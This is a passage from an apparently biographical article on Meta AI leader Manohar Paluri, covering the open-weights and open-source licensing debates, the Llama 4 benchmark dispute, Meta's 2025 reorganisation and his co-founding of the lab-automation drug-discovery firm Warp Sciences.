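This gives defenders of open weights a good reply. They can say that what matters is how much an open model adds to what attackers could do without it, and so far it seems to have made familiar attacks cheaper and faster. Closing a model doesn't make it harmless either. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached real-world systems.

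They can also point to benefits that closed models can't easily match. Carnegie Endowment (2026), drawing on ten public discussions at the India AI Impact Summit, found speakers presenting open-source AI as a route to inclusive development, national sovereignty and catching up in the global competition. Basis Point Insight's *What Silicon Valley’s Open-Weight AI Push Means for India* describes how a bank could keep its customer data in house and change models when it liked, so that it wouldn't depend on any one supplier. A study by the Linux Foundation (2026) and Meta found that 76% of Indian start-ups use open-source AI, though Meta has an interest in that result. Paluri had made a similar appeal in India in October 2024, telling reporters at a Meta event that the company was trying to add high-quality Indian-language text to Llama, according to TelecomLive's *Trying to bring high-quality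 Indian language tokens into Llama*.

The reply is weaker on monitoring. The developer of a closed model can block an attacker's account when it notices an attack, but nobody can cut off an attacker who has downloaded an open model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns that skilled attackers may choose open models for this reason, and that Anthropic's reports on the misuse of its own models therefore probably understate what the most capable attackers do. David Chismon of the NCSC argued in September 2026 that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If so, giving everyone the same model helps attackers more than defenders.

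On this evidence, releasing a model that is no better than what attackers can already get does limited harm and considerable good. Releasing a model ahead of all others is much harder to justify, because it would give attackers more new capabilities and its developer could never withdraw it. Llama 3 was close to the most capable models in 2024, and Paluri did not say whether he would stop releasing weights if models reached a certain level of ability.

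### Whether Llama is open source

Meta regularly called Llama open source, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, objected from Llama 2 onwards. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the organisation welcomed the wider access but said Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". Under that definition, a licence may not discriminate against groups of people or fields of activity. Llama's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and it banned certain uses.

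In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate definition for AI, which also requires information about the training data. Meta rejected it. According to OODA Loop, Meta spokesperson Faith Eischen said that "there is no single open source AI definition" and that older definitions didn't fit today's models. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, compared the critics to people who insist that only vinyl counts as good music. The organisation answered in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that Llama 3 failed even the older definition, and that newer licences had added restrictions, including one on users in the European Union.

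Del Rey set this dispute aside at the start of the interview, so Paluri didn't have to take a position. In *Meta's open source push*, Mathew reports that Paluri did discuss with the Economic Times the criticism that Llama was not open enough. The dispute makes little difference to his argument about customising, because customising a model requires only its weights. But it weakens his comparison with open operating systems, because outsiders can't inspect training data that Meta has not disclosed.

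The two main criticisms of Llama's licence also conflict. The Open Source Initiative objected to Meta's bans on some uses, while security analysts complained that Meta couldn't enforce them. A licence that met the Initiative's definition of open source would have allowed the Chinese researchers to build ChatBIT.

### Loss of control and regulation

Paluri appears to have made no public statement on how governments should regulate AI or on loss of control, the danger that people might be unable to stop or correct an advanced AI system. He mentioned neither subject in his two conversations with Fortune. His call for "checks and balances" on applications could refer to laws or to companies' own rules. At LlamaCon he helped demonstrate an API for Llama, which let developers train a model on Meta's servers and then download the new weights. Engadget's live report includes no remarks from him on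 safety.

Others close to the company did consider limits on openness. The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI* reports that, after the first Llama release, Zuckerberg accepted that Meta would have to reconsider its approach if AI reached superintelligence. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who funds AI safety work, told Goldman in 2024 that he was not against open language models, but added, "I don't think it's appropriate to keep releasing ever more powerful versions."

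## Reorganisation at Meta, departure and Warp Sciences, 2025–2026

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. It was the first Llama generation built as a mixture of experts, a design that splits much of the network into sub-networks called experts and adds a small router to pick a few of them for each token. Maverick, the larger of the two models released that day, has 400 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token. It therefore needs about a twenty-fourth of the computation per token of the largest Llama 3 model, which uses all 405 billion of its parameters. Meta also previewed a much larger model, Behemoth, but later postponed its release.

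Many developers found Llama 4 disappointing, and an argument soon began over how Meta had tested it. Meta had announced that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick scored 1,417 on LMArena, a website where people type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and the gap between two scores predicts how often people will prefer one model to the other:

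P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead, for example, should win about 64% of its votes. Maverick's score put it in second place. But Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation that developers could not download. It gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants. Its announcement had accurately used the word "experimental", but this was little help to developers, who would reasonably have expected the score to apply to the model they were getting.

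An anonymous post made a more serious accusation, that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Al-Dahle, who ran the generative AI unit, denied it and blamed the uneven quality on online services that had not yet set up the models properly. In January 2026 LeCun, who had left Meta by then, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This fits the LMArena entry, but using different models is not the same as training on test questions.

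Paluri was still working on Llama that April, but this doesn't show that he had any part in the LMArena entry. Ramesh mentions neither Llama 4 nor the dispute in her account of his career.

### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Zuckerberg responded by bringing in new leaders. On 30 June 2025 he announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division that combined the Llama teams, FAIR and the AI product teams. He put Alexandr Wang, the former chief executive of the data-labelling company Scale AI, in charge. In August Wang divided the new organisation into four parts and dissolved the unit that had been responsible for Llama. One of the four, TBD Lab, took over training Meta's largest models.

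Several senior people left over the following months. The Star's *Meta's chief revenue officer Hegeman leaves to launch startup* (2025) reported in November that Hegeman and Clara Shih, who ran the business AI unit, were leaving, and that LeCun was planning his own start-up.

Paluri stayed at Meta for another year. Ramesh says he held leadership roles involving the Llama organisation and Media Applied Research, a group within Meta Superintelligence Labs. She doesn't date either role or describe what Media Applied Research made. The group's name suggests images, video or sound, which would have brought him back towards computer vision.

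The date of his move is uncertain too. IIIT Hyderabad's profile, which says he "currently leads" the Llama work, is undated. His appearance at LlamaCon on 29 April 2025 is the last dated evidence of his involvement with Llama, and he can't have worked in Meta Superintelligence Labs before the end of June. He may have moved during the summer's reorganisation or later.

### Open weights after Llama

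The new division made Meta's policy on openness more cautious. In a July 2025 letter on "personal superintelligence", Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Paluri had argued in December 2024 that progress depended on openness.

Meta named its next models Muse. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, described the family that Meta launched on 8 September 2026 as open source. But Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open only on 15 October, according to its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), so Albergotti may have been describing Meta's plans. The headline of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) gives the version as 1.2, and the word "now" suggests that Meta had first offered the model without the weights. The October announcement covers only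 one model, so it isn't evidence that Meta opened the rest of the family.

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, uses 42 billion of them at a time, and can take in a million tokens at once. Meta designed it for coding and for agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Developers can download it from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, or use it through cloud platforms, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026). PyTorch has also added support for training it further, so developers can customise it. Customisation was central to Paluri's case for openness.

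Fewer of them will be able to do so than with Llama 3. Meta says Muse Spark Open runs on a desktop computer, Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio. But the router may select any of the experts for the next token, so the computer has to keep all 816 billion parameters in memory. Even compressed to half a byte each, as is common, they take up 408 gigabytes. The smallest Llama 3 model needs about four at the same precision. Training either model further takes considerably more memory than running it.

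Meta kept only partly to the policy Paluri had defended. It still gives away the weights of a strong model, but it seems to have done so after a delay rather than at launch. A delay has some merit because it lets a company see how people misuse a model while it can still block their accounts.

### Leaving Meta

Paluri announced in September 2026 that he was leaving Meta after 14 years. Ramesh does not say why. Albergotti reported on 9 September that Andrew Tulloch, a highly paid researcher at TBD Lab, was also leaving and had waited until after the Muse launch. There is no evidence that the two departures had a common cause.

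Paluri most likely left Meta for Warp Sciences, which presented him as a co-founder and its chief technology officer on 22 October. His last position at Meta was vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Kumar (2026) in *DJ Patil, Manohar Paluri co-found firm to accelerate drug discovery*.

Warp's chief executive, Kevin Weil, was OpenAI's chief product officer and then led its science unit until April 2026. The chief operating officer, DJ Patil, was the US government's first chief data scientist. The fourth founder, Solomon Reisberg, led medicinal chemistry at Terremoto Biosciences and is the only one with a background in making drugs.

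Warp launched with $215 million from investors led by Lightspeed Venture Partners. Stanciuc's *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M* (2026) reports that the deal valued the company at $865 million, including the new money. The investors therefore received about a quarter of the company, which had about 20 employees at the time. Weil had originally sought about $150 million, according to the data firm Dealroom, cited in Nexithon Technologies' *Warp Sciences Raised $215 Million Before It Had a Product* (2026).

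### Making a thousand variants

Warp is a contract research organisation, a company that does laboratory work for drug makers, who choose the molecules and keep control of their projects. It does not plan to develop drugs of its own. Its first service is lead optimisation, the stage at which a drug maker tries to improve a promising molecule, called the lead.

A lead usually has some but not all of the properties of a good drug. It may act on the right protein but also on several others, which causes side effects, or the liver may break it down within minutes. Chemists try to correct this by changing parts of the molecule, for example by replacing a hydrogen atom with fluorine. If a molecule has three places that chemists can change, and ten groups of atoms could go in each, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible variants. According to Stanciuc, researchers often make hundreds or thousands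 of them.

For each variant, a chemist has to work out a series of reactions, carry them out, purify the product and check that it is the intended compound. Tests then measure how strongly the compound acts on its target and what else it does, and chemists use the results to choose the next variants. Nexithon Technologies estimates that a medicinal chemist can spend weeks on a handful of variants. AI can propose new molecules in far less time, so the slow part is now making and testing them.

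Warp plans to start with human chemists and automate their work gradually. The chemists will wear cameras and pressure-sensing gloves while running experiments for customers. The cameras will record what a chemist does, and the gloves will measure what video can't show, such as how firmly the chemist grips a glass vial or presses a stopper into a flask.

Warp will use these recordings to train models that control robots. It would probably do this by imitation, training a model to predict the chemist's next movement from the camera images at a given moment. Once the predictions are accurate enough, a robotic arm can carry out the movements. Robots would take over one task after another, while people supervise and handle exceptions.

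The experiments also produce chemical data, such as which reactions worked and how each variant performed in the tests. Models trained on this data could suggest better variants or more reliable reactions. Weil told Bloomberg that frontier AI models have not yet changed this field the way they have changed software and mathematics because it is more "experimentally driven", and that "the models need to see that data". Paluri similarly wrote on LinkedIn, according to Ramesh, that Warp wants each experiment to inform the ones after it.

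The plan suits his background in robotics and video recognition well. He has no known experience in chemistry, which Reisberg presumably handles.

Nearly all of this is still a plan. By its launch Warp had a laboratory in South San Francisco and had bought robotic arms and AI chips. Nexithon Technologies writes as if the chemists were already wearing the gloves, but Stanciuc says they "will" wear them, which is the safer reading for a company this new. As of 26 October Warp had not named a customer, and there are no published results on how well its robots work.

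### Why the work is in China

American drug makers have long sent this work to Chinese companies, above all WuXi AppTec, because those companies are cheaper and faster. Nexithon Technologies, citing Reuters, reports that in a 2024 survey of 124 biotechnology companies by their American trade association, 74% had contracts with Chinese providers for preclinical or clinical services.

Warp is counting on politics to change this. The BIOSECURE Act, which became law in December 2025, restricts federal contracts and grants that involve certain foreign biotechnology companies. In June 2026 the Pentagon added WuXi AppTec to a list of companies it links to China's military. Weil also told Bloomberg that some drug makers worry about sharing sensitive data with Chinese contractors.

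It is uncertain how much this will help Warp. The law doesn't ban all Chinese providers, and a judge blocked the Pentagon's listing of WuXi AppTec in August. Companies that don't depend on federal money can still choose the cheapest laboratory, so Warp will also have to compete on price and speed.

### Doubts about automated laboratories

Chemistry is difficult to automate because so little of it is uniform. O'Shei (2026), in *Warp Sciences bets robotics can onshore drug discovery*, points out that robots must handle liquids of different thickness, sensitive reagents and reactions with unpredictable yields. This takes much more flexibility than picking up identical parts in a factory. Whenever a reaction fails or a vessel gets dirty, a person has to step in, which reduces the savings from automation.

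The problem grows with the number of steps. Suppose a robot completes each step of a synthesis without help 95% of the time, and failures are independent. It will finish an eight-step synthesis unaided only 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of the time. A laboratory that makes hundreds of variants would need people on hand all day.

The A-Lab at Berkeley uses robots to make new materials from powders. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that it works through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but that a jammed rack or a spilled sample can stop everything. A graduate student then gets an alert at night and tries to solve the problem through the laboratory's cameras. In 2023 the A-Lab's researchers reported that it had made dozens of new materials on its own. They later had to correct the paper after outside scientists questioned whether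 the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

That second problem should be less serious for Warp, because its customers will ask for particular molecules and chemists have standard ways of checking whether they have made the right one. Breakdowns are a bigger worry, since Warp's margin depends on how rarely people have to intervene.

A further objection is that most laboratory procedures can be automated but often aren't worth automating, as Abhishaike Mahajan (2026) argues in *Heuristics for lab robotics, and where its future may go*. A liquid handler, a machine that moves exact amounts of liquid between tubes, can repeat a task thousands of times, but someone has to program it for each task first. If programming takes 40 hours and each run saves two, the machine has to do the same job 20 times to make up the programming time. In lead optimisation, each variant may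 need a slightly different procedure.

Warp's recordings could matter most here. A robot that had learned general skills such as pouring, weighing and filtering from watching chemists might need little or no new programming for a new molecule, and automation would then be worthwhile even for short runs. Warp has yet to demonstrate that robots can learn such skills reliably enough for customers' projects.

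Nexithon Technologies raises a similar doubt about the chemical data. Every customer's molecules are different, so a model trained on one project may be of little use in the next. Data from many projects would help, if customers let Warp train on results they normally keep secret. But to attract that many customers, Warp has to be competitive before it has the data, while people still do most of the work at American wages. Its investors' money can cover the extra cost for a while.
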